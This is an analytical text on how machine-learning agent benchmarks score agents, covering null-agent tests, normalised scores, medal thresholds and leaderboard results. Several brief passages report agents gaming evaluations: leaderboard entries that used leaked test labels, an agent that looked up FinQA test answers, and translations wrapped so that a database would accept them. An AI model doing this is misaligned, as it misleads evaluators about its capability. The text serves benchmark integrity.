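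The product formula gives a rough estimate of how much such repairs would raise the medal rate. If every run ended with a valid file, and the additional files won medals at the same rate as the existing ones, the any-medal rate would rise from 16.9% to about 20% for AIDE with o1-preview, and from 0.8% to about 2% for MLAB. These estimates are probably too high, since runs are more likely to fail on hard tasks. Even so, MLAB would remain far behind AIDE with the same model, so its developers would do better to work on the quality of its solutions.

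A sudden drop in a normally high completion rate can also reveal a fault. If an agent that usually submits a valid file in 97% of runs falls to 80%, something has broken, and it may be the test rather than the agent. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from their tests of an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. During a network outage, the agent could not reach its language model, and the test software recorded 109 failed translations. The researchers now record such cases as inconclusive.

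### The null-agent test

Grynets and colleagues also propose a simple test for any metric that someone wants to use as a headline result: before trusting it, score an agent that does nothing. Let $f$ be the metric, with higher values better, $a_\varnothing$ the null agent and $a_{\text{ref}}$ a real agent that serves as the reference. The metric passes if

$$f(a_\varnothing)+\varepsilon\le f(a_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \varepsilon>0$$

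The real agent must beat the null agent by at least $\varepsilon$. The paper does not give a general value for this margin. It reports a difference between two real agents only if the difference exceeds the combined spread of repeated runs, which would also be a sensible minimum for $\varepsilon$. If a metric fails the test, the paper rules out using it to tune prompts or train an agent.

In their own project, the null agent was an empty migration, which translates no code. It outscored the real agent on every headline metric published by then. They trace this to faults in two metrics.

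One metric counted how often PostgreSQL accepted the translated code. PostgreSQL accepts a function without checking that the tables and other objects named inside it exist, so an agent could get a bad translation accepted by wrapping it in a function. About 78% of the acceptances were uninformative for this reason. They also distorted a comparison with human-written translations, in which PostgreSQL appeared to accept the agent's code about 6 percentage points less often. Where PostgreSQL did check the references, the gap was 0.45 points, which chance could easily explain.

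The other metric compared what the translated code printed with what the original printed in Oracle. It gave the full score of 1 when both outputs were empty. Of the first 20 pieces of code in the test set, 11 print nothing in Oracle, so an empty migration would average at least 0.55 on those 20.

Grynets and colleagues checked 216 pieces of translated code against a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct. They also found that making translations more faithful can lower a completion count. Two translations had wrongly returned an empty value where the original code raised an error. After the researchers taught the agent how Oracle handles one type of query, both translations raised the same error as the original, and the number of accepted translations fell.

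The outcome of the test depends on what counts as doing nothing. On MLE-bench, GPT-4o in AIDE has a valid submission rate of 54.9%. This metric passes the test if the null agent submits no file and scores 0%, but fails if the null agent copies the sample submission, which would score close to 100%. On a machine-learning benchmark, the null agent should therefore submit the simplest file that the grader accepts. The any-medal rate would probably still pass with that null agent.

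Whether a metric passes the test also depends on the reference agent. For one medical competition from MLE-bench, scored by AUC, Kenia and colleagues report 0.454 for AIDE, 0.500 for ML-Master and 0.540 for R&D-Agent, with a human reference of 0.600. Any file of constant predictions scores 0.5, so AUC would fail the test with AIDE as the reference, but because of the agent's poor performance rather than a flaw in the metric. When a metric fails, it is worth trying a stronger reference agent before discarding the metric.

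### Empty submissions that scored well

Other researchers have found similar faults in published benchmarks. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agent runs, mostly on tasks such as software repair and web research. In WildClawBench, a test of long real-world tasks, they found that an empty, invalid submission had received full marks. They measure the size of such an error as

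$$G=S_{\text{exploit}}-S_{\text{intended}}$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score obtained through the flaw and $S_{\text{intended}}$ the score without it. When they added a check of the submitted files and scored this submission again, the full marks disappeared, which gives $G=1.00$. An error of this kind does not require the agent to look for a loophole, because the grader gives the credit by itself. It is also the opposite of the problem with constant predictions. A file of zeros passes a format check that works as intended, whereas here even a basic format check would have prevented the error.

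Such flaws were uncommon in some of the benchmarks they examined. Of the 105 WildClawBench runs they had picked out as suspicious, only 6 had a flaw that affected the score. They found none in 139 runs of MLS-Bench Lite, a benchmark of machine-learning research problems.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Agents have to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit the cleaned records with a description and a log. An empty data file with a tidy description and log scored 0.648 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records, because the scorer compared the records with the agent's own description of them instead of the true data.

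The ComtradeBench leaderboard also included a less extreme null agent, a fixed script that did the task without a language model. It scored 96.8 out of 100, while agents using Kimi and Claude each scored 97.5. The script scored nearly as high because the scaffold handled retries, duplicates and the final submission for every agent, leaving few decisions to the language model.

Zhang and colleagues then left these decisions to the model and scored the submitted records against the true ones. The average F1 scores of eight models that the benchmark had barely distinguished now ranged from 0 to 0.974. Both changes were necessary, because with only the new scorer the scaffold still made the decisions and the models still tied, while with only the new scaffold the old scorer still gave credit for empty or wrong data. A scaffold that saved a copy of the sample submission at the start of every run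 would similarly bring almost any language model's valid submission rate close to 100%.

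## Scores measured between a baseline and a reference

A completion rate is easy to average across tasks because each run counts as 1 or 0, but scores for prediction quality come in many different units. *DSBench* uses 18 metrics for its 74 prediction tasks, and *NatureBench* uses 81 metrics for its 90.

Suppose a benchmark has two tasks. The first uses AUC, and the second uses the negated average error of predicted house prices, so that higher is better on both. Agent A gets an AUC of 0.80 and misses the prices by $25,000 on average. Agent B submits a constant for the first task, which gives an AUC of 0.50, and misses the prices by $24,000 on average. The raw scores average −12,499.60 for A and −11,999.75 for B, so B wins without having learned anything on the first task. If the benchmark gave the prices in millions of dollars, A would win by 0.39 to 0.24.

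A normalised score removes the units. It measures how far a result lies along the way from a fixed baseline $b$ to a fixed reference $g$:

$$s=\frac{p-b}{g-b}$$

Here $p$ is the agent's raw score. The baseline gets 0 and the reference gets 1. If the baseline is a degenerate submission, a file of constants should score at or near 0, whatever the metric.

### The Relative Performance Gap

*DSBench* averages this quantity over its competitions, after replacing negative values with 0, and calls the result the Relative Performance Gap (RPG):

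$$\text{RPG}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\left(\frac{p_i-b_i}{g_i-b_i},\,0\right)$$

$N$ is the number of competitions, $p_i$ is the score of the agent's file in competition $i$, and $g_i$ is the highest score in that competition. An appendix defines the baseline $b_i$ as the performance of "the original submission file in the competition". This is presumably the sample submission, in which case a copy of it gets exactly 0. A higher RPG is better, despite the word "gap".

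Take a competition scored by AUC, where higher is better. If the sample file gets 0.50, the best entry 0.90 and the agent 0.80, the agent's normalised score is

$$\frac{0.80-0.50}{0.90-0.50}=0.75$$

The same formula works when lower is better. One DSBench competition asks for the number of bicycles rented in Washington, D.C., in each hour. Its metric is an error computed on the logarithms of the predicted and true counts, and the example rows of its sample file predict 0 rentals. Suppose that the sample file has an error of 4.8, the best entry 0.4 and the agent 0.6:

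$$\frac{0.6-4.8}{0.4-4.8}=\frac{-4.2}{-4.4}\approx 0.95$$

Both differences are negative, so the signs cancel.

Much of the agent's score of 0.95 comes from the very poor baseline. Suppose the best constant prediction, somewhere near a typical hourly count, has an error of 1.5. A file with that constant in every row would score 0.75 without using any input features. If that file were the baseline instead, it would score 0 and the agent would score 0.82. Degenerate files therefore score near zero only if the baseline is the best of them, and a sample submission often isn't.

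*Apodex Discovery* (2026), which describes a set of benchmarks for AI research, assigns a score of 0 to the result of a trivial policy, such as a random guess or a default recipe, and 1 to the best known result. Scores again depend on which trivial policy is chosen. On the earlier test set with 50 positives in 1,000 rows, random guessing gets an accuracy of about 50%, while a file of zeros gets 95%. If the best known accuracy is 97%, the file of zeros scores 0.96 on a scale that starts at random guessing.

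### Clipping at zero

The maximum in the RPG formula turns every negative score into 0. In the AUC example, this makes very different outcomes look the same:

| Outcome | AUC | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant file | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that ranks cases backwards | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Crash, no file | none | undefined | 0, if it counts at all |

The formula does not define $p$ for a missing file, which presumably counts as 0.

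Anyone using these results would need to distinguish the three cases. A constant gives no information, and a crash is easy to notice. But a model that ranks patients backwards would lead a hospital to prioritize the wrong patients, and its RPG would not reveal the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results in the chatbot competition show that models can do worse than a constant. If the constant were the baseline, such a model and the constant would both get 0.

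Clipping also raises averages. An agent that scores 0.2 above the baseline on one task and 0.2 below it on another averages 0, but clipping the negative score to 0 raises the average to 0.1. An agent whose models are no better than the baseline overall can therefore get a positive RPG from luck alone, as long as its results vary.

Limiting negative scores prevents a single disaster from canceling an agent's successes on many other tasks. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well agents tune the settings of a training program, uses a milder limit, cutting off each task's score at −1 and 1. The backward model in the table would keep its −0.50, and even the worst possible model would subtract no more from an agent's total than one complete success adds. AgentHPOBench also reports the share of tasks on which the agent beats the baseline.

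### Starter code and human notebooks as baselines

Many benchmarks use a stronger baseline than a constant prediction. MLAgentBench, a set of 13 tasks from 2023, supplies working starter code and counts a run as a success if it improves on the starter code's result by 10%. This rule is pass-or-fail and has no upper reference. A submission that predicts a constant would usually fail if the starter code trains a reasonable model.

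How hard it is to improve on the starter code by 10% depends on how the benchmark expresses the metric. If the starter code has an accuracy of 60%, the agent needs 66%. If it has an accuracy of 92%, the agent would need 101.2%, which is impossible. But if the benchmark uses error rate instead, the agent only has to reduce the error from 8% to 7.2%, which is an accuracy of 92.8%.

The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes RE-Bench, a benchmark of seven research tasks that human experts and AI agents work on under the same conditions. Each task provides a starting solution, a machine with one to six H100 graphics cards and a way to score progress. The scale runs from 0 for the starting solution to 1 for a reference solution. The natural null agent here returns the starting solution unchanged, so it scores 0.

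*IDA-Bench* (2025), which tests language models on guided data analysis, measures agents against a notebook written by a person. For a metric where lower is better, its score is

$$\frac{\text{notebook}-\text{agent}}{\text{notebook}-\text{theoretical optimum}}$$

and for other metrics both differences change direction. The upper end is a perfect score rather than the best result that anyone has achieved, so noise in the data may put 1 out of reach. Negative scores stay negative, and the average covers only runs with a valid submission. *IDA-Bench* also reports the share of runs that score above −5%, to count agents that come very close to the notebook.

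*NatureBench* compares the agent's result only with the published result and has no lower baseline. It subtracts the published result from the agent's, reverses the sign if lower is better, and divides by the absolute value of the published result.

To compare these rules, suppose that a constant gets an AUC of 0.50 on some task, the starter code 0.70 and a human notebook 0.80. The best known result is 0.90, which also serves as the reference solution and the published result. An agent reaches 0.84. Before any clipping, the scores are:

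| Scale | Agent | Constant file |
|---|---|---|
| Constant to best result, as in *DSBench* | 0.85 | 0 |
| Starting solution to reference solution, as in RE-Bench | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Human notebook to perfect score, as in *IDA-Bench* | 0.20 | −1.50 |
| Relative to the published result, as in *NatureBench* | −0.07 | −0.44 |

The agent would also pass the MLAgentBench rule, because 0.84 is 20% above 0.70. All these numbers describe the same file, so a reader who sees 0.20 on one benchmark and 0.85 on another cannot conclude that the second agent did better.

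A score of 0 also means something different in each row. On the first scale, it means the agent has learned nothing useful, while on the third it means the agent has done as well as the notebook's author. Only the first scale gives a constant file a score of 0 on every task. On the third, the constant file's score depends on how good the notebook is. If the notebook had an AUC of 0.95 instead of 0.80, that score would fall from −1.5 to −9.

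### AIRS-Bench and its infinite scores

AIRS-Bench consists of 20 tasks from machine-learning papers, on which agents try to match the state of the art (SOTA), meaning the best published result. It uses a logarithm, because an improvement is usually harder to achieve when the result is already close to perfect. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, give the formula as

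$$NS=\frac{\phi(s)-\phi(s_{\min})}{\phi(s_{\text{sota}})-\phi(s_{\min})},\qquad \phi(s)=-\log_{10}\left|s-s_{\text{opt}}\right|$$

Here $s$ is the agent's score, $s_{\min}$ the worst score any agent has received on the task, $s_{\text{sota}}$ the best published score when the benchmark appeared, and $s_{\text{opt}}$ the perfect score. $\phi$ rises by 1 each time the distance to a perfect score shrinks to a tenth, so going from 90% to 99% accuracy counts as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. An invalid submission gets 0, the same as the worst valid one.

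Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, report results on these tasks for an agent from Meta that runs many experiments in parallel. On a task that involves writing code, the published result is 0.187 and the agent's best run scored 0.281. The figures fit a worst score of 0 and a perfect score of 1:

$$\phi(0)=0,\qquad \phi(0.187)=-\log_{10}0.813\approx 0.090,\qquad \phi(0.281)=-\log_{10}0.719\approx 0.143$$

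Dividing 0.143 by 0.090 gives about 1.59, which matches the paper's score of 159.4 on a scale where the published result is 100. Without the logarithm, the score would be 0.281/0.187, or about 1.50.

For some tasks the paper gives a normalised score of infinity. One is FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, where the published result is 0.7803 and one of AIRA2's four runs scored a perfect 1.0. The infinite value arises as follows:

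1. The distance between the run's score and the perfect score is $|1-1|=0$.
2. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches 0, so $\phi$, which has a minus sign, becomes infinite.
3. The denominator stays finite. With a worst score of 0, it is $-\log_{10}0.2197$, or about 0.66.
4. An infinite number divided by 0.66 is infinite.
5. The average over the four runs contains one infinite value, so it is infinite too.

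The four runs had an average raw score of 0.6713, which is below the published result. One run was perfect, so the other three must have averaged about 0.56. If those three had equal scores, each would have a normalised score of about 0.54. The average normalised score doesn't show any of this, because the perfect run makes it infinite. An audit found that the agent in the perfect run had looked up the test answers, but the formula would also give an infinite score to a perfect run achieved without cheating.

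The scale is already steep just below a perfect score. On FinQA, a raw score of 0.99 would give 3.0 and 0.999 would give 4.6. With 1,000 test questions, getting the last one right would raise a run's score from 4.6 to infinity. A benchmark could prevent this by setting a minimum distance from a perfect score, such as half a question, or by capping each task's score, as *AgentHPOBench* does.

An extremely poor baseline can inflate the scores of weak results. In one task, agents predict the free energy of molecules, and the published error is 7.53. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that an older agent's best run had an error of 17.63, more than twice as large, but scored 97.0 out of 100. The formula gives that score only if the baseline, which is the worst error on record, is more than a trillion times the published error. On that scale, an error 100,000 times the published one would score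 about 60. In a traffic-forecasting task with a published error of 0.622, AIRA2's best run had an error of about 472 billion and scored 18.8.

Because $s_{\min}$ is the worst score any agent has obtained on the task, one absurdly bad submission raises every other submission's score, and a degenerate file can score far above 0. If $s_{\min}$ were instead the score of a constant prediction, 0 would keep the same meaning however badly later agents did.

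A difference between two averages also becomes hard to interpret. Foster and colleagues gave a research agent a component that predicts which of the agent's ideas are worth running, and the average score rose from 0.684 to 0.729. On the free-energy task, a gain of 0.045 requires cutting the error to less than a third. On the coding task, the same gain requires going from the published result of 0.187 to about 0.195.

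### A baseline too close to the reference

A normalised score divides by the gap between the baseline and the reference, so a small gap inflates small differences. Consider two tasks scored by AUC:

| | Baseline | Reference | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, AUC | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Task 2, AUC | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Average normalised score | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

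Agent C has learned a great deal on the first task. Agent D has gained only 0.01 on the second, which may be no more than the usual variation between two seeds, yet its average score is twice C's. D would have scored 3 on the second task if it had reached 0.92.

*AgentHPOBench* caps its task scores for this reason. The cap would reduce the score of 3 to 1, but D would still rank above C, because a gain of 0.01 is enough for full marks. Leaving out tasks where the gap is not clearly larger than the spread between repeated runs of the baseline would be safer.

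### Large shortfalls in an average

A small denominator distorts scores more when the result is below the baseline. An agent that gets 0.84 on the second task above is 0.05 below the baseline and scores −5. It would need five perfect scores on other tasks to offset that.

*NatureBench* does not clip its scores, so its mean and median can differ greatly. Claude Opus 4.7 has a median score of −0.007 over the 90 tasks, which puts it within 1% of the published result on a typical task, but its mean is −4.54. The scores must add up to about −409, and a single score of −400 would account for nearly all of that.

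An ordinary submission can receive such a score. If the published error is 0.001 and the agent's error is 0.401, the score is −0.400/0.001 = −400. The NatureBench paper attributes the extreme values to published results that are close to perfect, which make the denominator tiny. This explanation applies to error metrics, where a perfect result is 0. With a metric such as AUC, a published result of 0.99 gives a denominator of 0.99, and no agent can score below −1.

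The choice between mean and median also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first of the twelve agents by median but sixth by mean. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first by mean, at −2.02, but its median of −0.061 is lower than Opus 4.7's. A run without a valid score counts as −1, so a valid submission that scores below −1 leaves an agent with a lower mean than a failed run would.

The NatureBench team checked the tasks with extreme scores, found no errors in them, and reports the mean only for completeness. It relies mainly on the share of tasks where an agent matches or clearly beats the published result, with the median as a further summary. But an agent could go from terrible to mediocre on a third of the tasks without changing its median, if all those tasks stay in the lower half.

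### A weak reference

A score of 1 means the agent matched the reference, so how good that result is depends on how strong the reference is. For example, a baseline that always predicts a constant has an AUC of 0.50. If an agent's predictions reach 0.72, those same predictions score 1.10 with a reference of 0.70 but 0.55 with a reference of 0.90.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that nine of ten runs by the older agent beat the published result of 0.905 on the text classification task in AIRS-Bench. When almost every run passes the reference, the score is no longer much help in identifying especially good agents. The agents may be strong, the published method may have been weak, or the agents may have started from a pretrained model that could already do something very similar.

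*DSBench* avoids this problem by using the best result in each competition as the reference. This is demanding, and even the human code from Kaggle fell well short of it. But the reference then depends on how many people entered and how hard they tried, which varies between competitions.

*MLS-Bench* (2026), a set of machine-learning research problems, lets agents score above its reference. It runs several established methods on each problem and gives the worst of them 0 and the best, which is the reference, 0.5. The methods include the strongest one the developers could reproduce, so an agent must improve on it to score above 0.5. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on research agents that uses a 30-task version of the benchmark, explains that the scale follows an S-shaped curve that flattens out for metrics without an upper limit. A very large improvement therefore cannot dominate the average, and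 a perfect result cannot receive an infinite score.

Most of these problems have several settings, such as different datasets, and *JANUS* combines their scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the $K$ scores and takes the $K$-th root. An agent that scores 0.8 in two settings and 0 in a third gets 0 for the whole problem, while an ordinary average would give 0.53. This prevents an agent from making up for a failure in one setting with good results in the others. But the agent in this example gets the same score as an invalid submission, even though its method beat the best baseline in two of the three settings.

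## Median and medal thresholds

One very bad result can dominate an average of normalised scores, and one perfect result can make it infinite. A benchmark avoids both problems if it records only whether each score passes a threshold from the human leaderboard. For $R$ runs, the pass rate is

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\mathbf{1}[\,p_j\text{ passes }t_j\,]$$

where $p_j$ is the score of run $j$, $t_j$ is the threshold in that competition, and the term in the sum is 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. No run can add more than $1/R$ to the result or subtract anything from it. MLE-bench has four thresholds for each competition: the median and the cut-offs for bronze, silver and gold.

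### Trivial files and the median

The above-median rate is the share of all runs that score higher than the median human entry on the leaderboard. A degenerate submission should normally fail this test, because most entrants train at least a simple model. Even if more than half of them had submitted the sample file, a copy of it would only tie the median and so fail. The rebuilt test sets in MLE-bench weaken this protection slightly, since a copy could score slightly higher on the new data than the same file did on the old.

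*MLZero* (2025), a paper on an agent that automates machine learning, lists the median and medal scores for low-complexity competitions in MLE-bench. In the eleven competitions below, the metric alone determines the score of a file that makes the same prediction for every example. AUC is 0.5 for any such file, and quadratic weighted kappa, which here measures agreement with a doctor's grading of eye disease, is 0. If the file gives each of $K$ classes the same probability, its log loss is $\ln K$, or 4.79 for 120 dog breeds.

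| Competition | Metric | Constant file | Median | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza requests | AUC | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.692 |
| Insulting comments | AUC | 0.5 | 0.778 | 0.791 |
| Bird calls | AUC | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.874 |
| Cancer in tissue images | AUC | 0.5 | 0.948 | 0.974 |
| Plant diseases | AUC | 0.5 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| Toxic comments | AUC | 0.5 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Cactus in aerial photographs | AUC | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
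| Eye disease | Kappa | 0 | 0.889 | 0.915 |
| Cats and dogs | Log loss (lower is better) | 0.693 | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| Leaf species | Log loss (lower is better) | 4.60 | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Dog breeds | Log loss (lower is better) | 4.79 | 0.472 | 0.046 |

The constant file falls short of the median in all eleven competitions. It comes closest in the pizza competition, where it scores 0.10 below the median and 0.19 below the bronze threshold.

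Some other competitions measure error in the units of the target, so the score for predicting a constant depends on how much the target varies. In the New York taxi fare competition, the median entry has a root-mean-square error of about $3.60. The best constant prediction has an error equal to the standard deviation of the fares, so it would beat the median only if that standard deviation were below $3.60. This is unlikely because airport trips widen the spread of fares.

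Chan and colleagues report that sample submissions give results consistent with the human leaderboard, but they do not list the samples' scores beside the medians for all 75 competitions. Probably no sample submission in MLE-bench beats its competition's median, and grading the 75 files would confirm or refute this.

A submission that gives every case the same prediction is most likely to reach the median in competitions where people barely beat chance. Kenia and colleagues report a human reference AUC of 0.600 for one medical competition. A constant submission scores 0.5, which is 0.10 below that reference and may be even closer to the median. It would beat the median if most entrants had tuned their models to the public leaderboard and then fallen below 0.5 on the private one.

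The difficulty of beating the median also depends on which competitions the benchmark includes. Weco AI, the company behind AIDE, claimed that its agent beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle competitions the company had chosen. Chan and colleagues estimate that the models available at the time would have beaten the median in only about 10% of MLE-bench's competitions, which they take as evidence that their selection is harder.

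### From the median to a medal

The above-median rate is normally higher than the any-medal rate, but the gap varies between agents. Li, Wu and colleagues give above-median rates for the FM Agent and two competitors, which can be set beside the 2024 results:

| Agent | Above median | Any medal | Medals per above-median run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, GPT-4o | 14.4% | 8.7% | 60% |
| AIDE, o1-preview | 29.4% | 16.9% | 57% |
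| ML-Master | 44.9% | 29.3% | 65% |
| InternAgent | 48.4% | 36.4% | 75% |
| FM Agent | 51.6% | 43.6% | 84% |

AIDE with o1-preview earned a medal in a little more than half of the runs where it beat the median, while the FM Agent did so in 84%. The FM Agent's rates correspond to 116 above-median scores and 98 medals over 225 runs, so only 18 runs landed between the two thresholds. For an agent this strong, the above-median rate adds little information to the any-medal rate. It is more useful for weak agents, which may have too few medals to compare.

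Kaggle sets its medal cut-offs by the number of teams on the leaderboard, and MLE-bench copies the rule:

| Teams | Gold | Silver | Bronze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 10% | top 20% | top 40% |
| 100–249 | top 10 | top 20% | top 40% |
| 250–999 | top 10 + 0.2% | top 50 | top 100 |
| 1,000 or more | top 10 + 0.2% | top 5% | top 10% |

With 50 teams, gold goes to the top 5, silver to the top 10 and bronze to the top 20. The gold threshold "Top 10 + 0.2%" means ten places plus one more for every 500 teams. With 879 teams, that is 10 + 0.002 × 879 = 11.76, which rounds down to 11 places. With 1,315 teams, it is 12.63, which rounds down to 12. Bronze goes to the top 10% of those 1,315 teams, or 131.5, so the last bronze goes to place 131.

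| Teams | Last gold | Last silver | Last bronze | Gold or better | Bronze or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5th | 10th | 20th | 10% | 40% |
| 879 | 11th | 50th | 100th | 1.3% | 11.4% |
| 1,315 | 12th | 65th | 131st | 0.9% | 10.0% |

As a share of the $N$ teams, bronze therefore reaches down to

$$\text{bronze share}=\begin{cases}40\% & N<250\\[2pt] 100/N & 250\le N<1000\\[2pt] 10\% & N\ge 1000\end{cases}$$

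apart from rounding. A bronze medal can mean anything from the top 40% to the top 10%. Gold in the 50-team competition requires a place in the top 10%, which is only enough for bronze among 1,315 teams.

Chan and colleagues write that the cut-offs vary so that "a given medal should always reflect a similar level of achievement". This would be wrong if entrants were equally good in every competition, because bronze would be much harder to win in a large one. On a bell curve of skill, the bronze cut-off would be 0.25 standard deviations above the average in a small competition (top 40%) and 1.28 above it in a large one (top 10%).

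The claim makes more sense if large competitions attract many casual entrants. Suppose that 250 serious teams enter each large competition and that everyone else finishes below them. With 879 teams, the 100 bronze-or-better places then go to the best 40% of the serious teams, the same share as in a small competition where every team is serious. With 1,315 teams, 131 places go to the best 52% of them, so bronze becomes slightly easier. The number 250 is invented, but the example shows that the rule could be roughly fair. Chan and colleagues do not report testing this, which one could do by following people who enter competitions of many sizes and comparing their medal rates across sizes.

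An agent's medal total depends partly on the size of the competitions in the benchmark. An agent that always finishes just inside the top 30% would win bronze in competitions with at most 333 teams and no medal in larger ones. Its any-medal rate would be the share of those smaller competitions in the benchmark.

### Why the any-medal rate is the headline

Chan and colleagues chose the share of attempts that win any medal as the headline metric because they wanted a demanding target. To score 100%, an agent needs a medal in all 75 competitions. By October 2024, only nine people had won medals in that many different Kaggle competitions. They could choose which competitions to enter and had years to do it, while an agent has a day for each and cannot skip any. But they also had to beat rivals who kept improving until the deadline, whereas an agent faces a fixed leaderboard.

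Kaggle awards the title of Grandmaster to people with five gold medals, and AIDE with o1-preview averaged seven golds per pass through the 75 competitions. Chan and colleagues warn against taking this comparison too literally, because they made new test sets for most of the competitions and rewrote the grading code. Agents also usually have about 10% less training data than the human entrants had.

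Some of the competitions gave no medals on Kaggle, but MLE-bench applies the medal table to them anyway. Without a medal to win, strong competitors may not have entered or may have stopped early, and the cut-off would then be lower than if medals had been offered. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026), which describes an agent developed on the low-complexity competitions, points out that passing a benchmark's medal threshold is different from winning a medal in a live competition.

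Agents can also use methods that did not exist when people entered the older competitions. Two of the 75 competitions, on bird calls and whale calls, date from 2013. Chan and colleagues found that the 2024 agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones. Newer tools could explain this pattern, but the later competitions were also often harder, which could explain it too.

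### Progress since 2024

The first headline figure was 16.9%, for AIDE with o1-preview in October 2024. The benchmark's maintainers keep a public leaderboard of later results, where developers submit their own runs. The table's first row comes from the original paper, though the leaderboard gives 17.1% for the agent in that row. The other rows come from an April 2026 copy of the leaderboard, whose newest entry dates from 14 February.

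| Entry | Agent and model | Low | Medium | High | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | AIDE, o1-preview | 34.3% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| May 2025 | AIRA-dojo, o3 | 55.0% | 22.0% | 21.7% | 31.6% |
| Oct 2025 | FM Agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1% | 36.8% | 33.3% | 43.6% |
| Dec 2025 | Famou-Agent 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.8% | 57.9% | 40.0% | 59.6% |
| Jan 2026 | PiEvolve, mainly Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 58.8% | 40.0% | 61.3% |
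| Feb 2026 | MLEvolve, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3% | 57.9% | 42.2% | 61.3% |
| Feb 2026 | LoongFlow, Gemini 3 Flash (known leakage) | 77.3% | 63.2% | 40.0% | 62.7% |
| Feb 2026 | Disarray, several models (known leakage) | 90.9% | 72.8% | 71.1% | 77.8% |

The maintainers marked only LoongFlow and Disarray for known leakage, meaning the agent used test labels exposed by faults in some of the tasks. They later moved both entries to a separate list. The maintainers rely on developers to disclose leakage, so an unmarked entry may still have used leaked labels. Without the marked entries, the best result in the April copy is 61.3%, or 46 medals in 75 competitions.

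Better language models explain only part of the rise in medal rates from 16.9%. The second version of the FM Agent, listed on the leaderboard as Famou-Agent, gained 16 points in under three months with the same listed model. The rules let developers choose their own running time, and entries range from 12 to 36 hours. PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of competitions in 12 hours and 61.3% in 24.

From AIDE to MLEvolve, the any-medal rate rose by 46 percentage points on low-complexity competitions, 49 on medium and 32 on high. The complexity levels are based on an engineer's estimated working time, not on how good the medal-winning entries were. This may be why AIDE did no better on the medium competitions than on the high ones in 2024.

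A newer pair of results comes from outside the leaderboard. Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026), in *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, present PRAXIST, a system in which groups of agents run experiments and pass on what they learn. In August 2026 they reported its results on all 75 competitions beside those of Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent:

| System | Low | Medium | High | All | Gold medals |
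|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.8% | 76.3% | 53.3% | 73.3% | 34 |
| PRAXIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9% | 81.6% | 60.0% | 80.0% | 49 |

The 80.0% is the highest rate on the full benchmark among these results, but it is not directly comparable with the 16.9% from 2024. PRAXIST's result for each competition is its best officially graded attempt that passed an integrity check, while the 2024 figure is an average over single attempts. Li, Murtadha and colleagues do not compare their figures with the public leaderboard, because its entries follow different conventions and average several runs. The difference between the two systems is also uncertain, because their totals of 60 and 55 medals come from one pass each, and the researchers did not repeat the passes to measure how much the totals vary.

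Medal rates can be higher still on a handful of competitions. *EurekAgent* (Xin, Siow and colleagues, 2026) reports six medals in seven low-complexity competitions (85.7%) for an agent that ran once on each. It compares this agent with two others missing from the April copy of the leaderboard, AIBuildAI with Claude Opus 4.6 and MARS+ with Gemini 3 Pro. Each won five medals on the same seven competitions (71.4%), one fewer than the first-place agent.

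AI developers also use MLE-bench in the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, published in April 2026, includes an MLE-bench evaluation in its section on AI self-improvement. In the model card for M2.7, the Chinese AI company MiniMax reports a medal rate of 66.6% and ranks the model behind Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. This is the company's own figure and covers only MLE-bench Lite, the subset of 22 low-complexity competitions. It must be an average over several runs, since 66.6% of 22 is not a whole number.

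A Lite result is a weak guide to performance on the full benchmark. On the public leaderboard, three entries with low-complexity rates of 67% to 68% have overall rates of 35.1%, 38.7% and 50.7%. If M2.7 followed the same pattern, its overall rate could be anywhere in that range. Its 66.6% on Lite should be compared with MLEvolve's low-complexity rate of 80.3%, not with MLEvolve's overall rate of 61.3%.

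### Near misses

A threshold gives the same result to every score on one side of it, so an improvement counts only if it moves a score across the threshold. An agent that finishes one place below bronze in every competition has an any-medal rate of 0%, and so does an agent that always finishes last.

In the cactus competition, where models detect cactuses in aerial photographs, a submission can miss a medal by a tiny margin. *MLE-World* (2026), a paper on predicting the results of machine-learning experiments, reports that 150 teams share a perfect AUC of 1.0. A submission with 0.99996 beats 87.7% of the leaderboard, which implies that there are about 1,220 teams. The top 10%, or about 122 teams, therefore all have perfect scores. The bronze, silver and gold cut-offs are all exactly 1.0, so a perfect score wins gold and any lower score wins no medal.

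Suppose the new test set has 3,300 images, a quarter of which contain no cactus. There are then about two million pairs of one image with a cactus and one without. A score of 0.99996 means that the submission ranks about 80 of these pairs in the wrong order. It earns no medal, so it counts the same as a crash in the any-medal rate.

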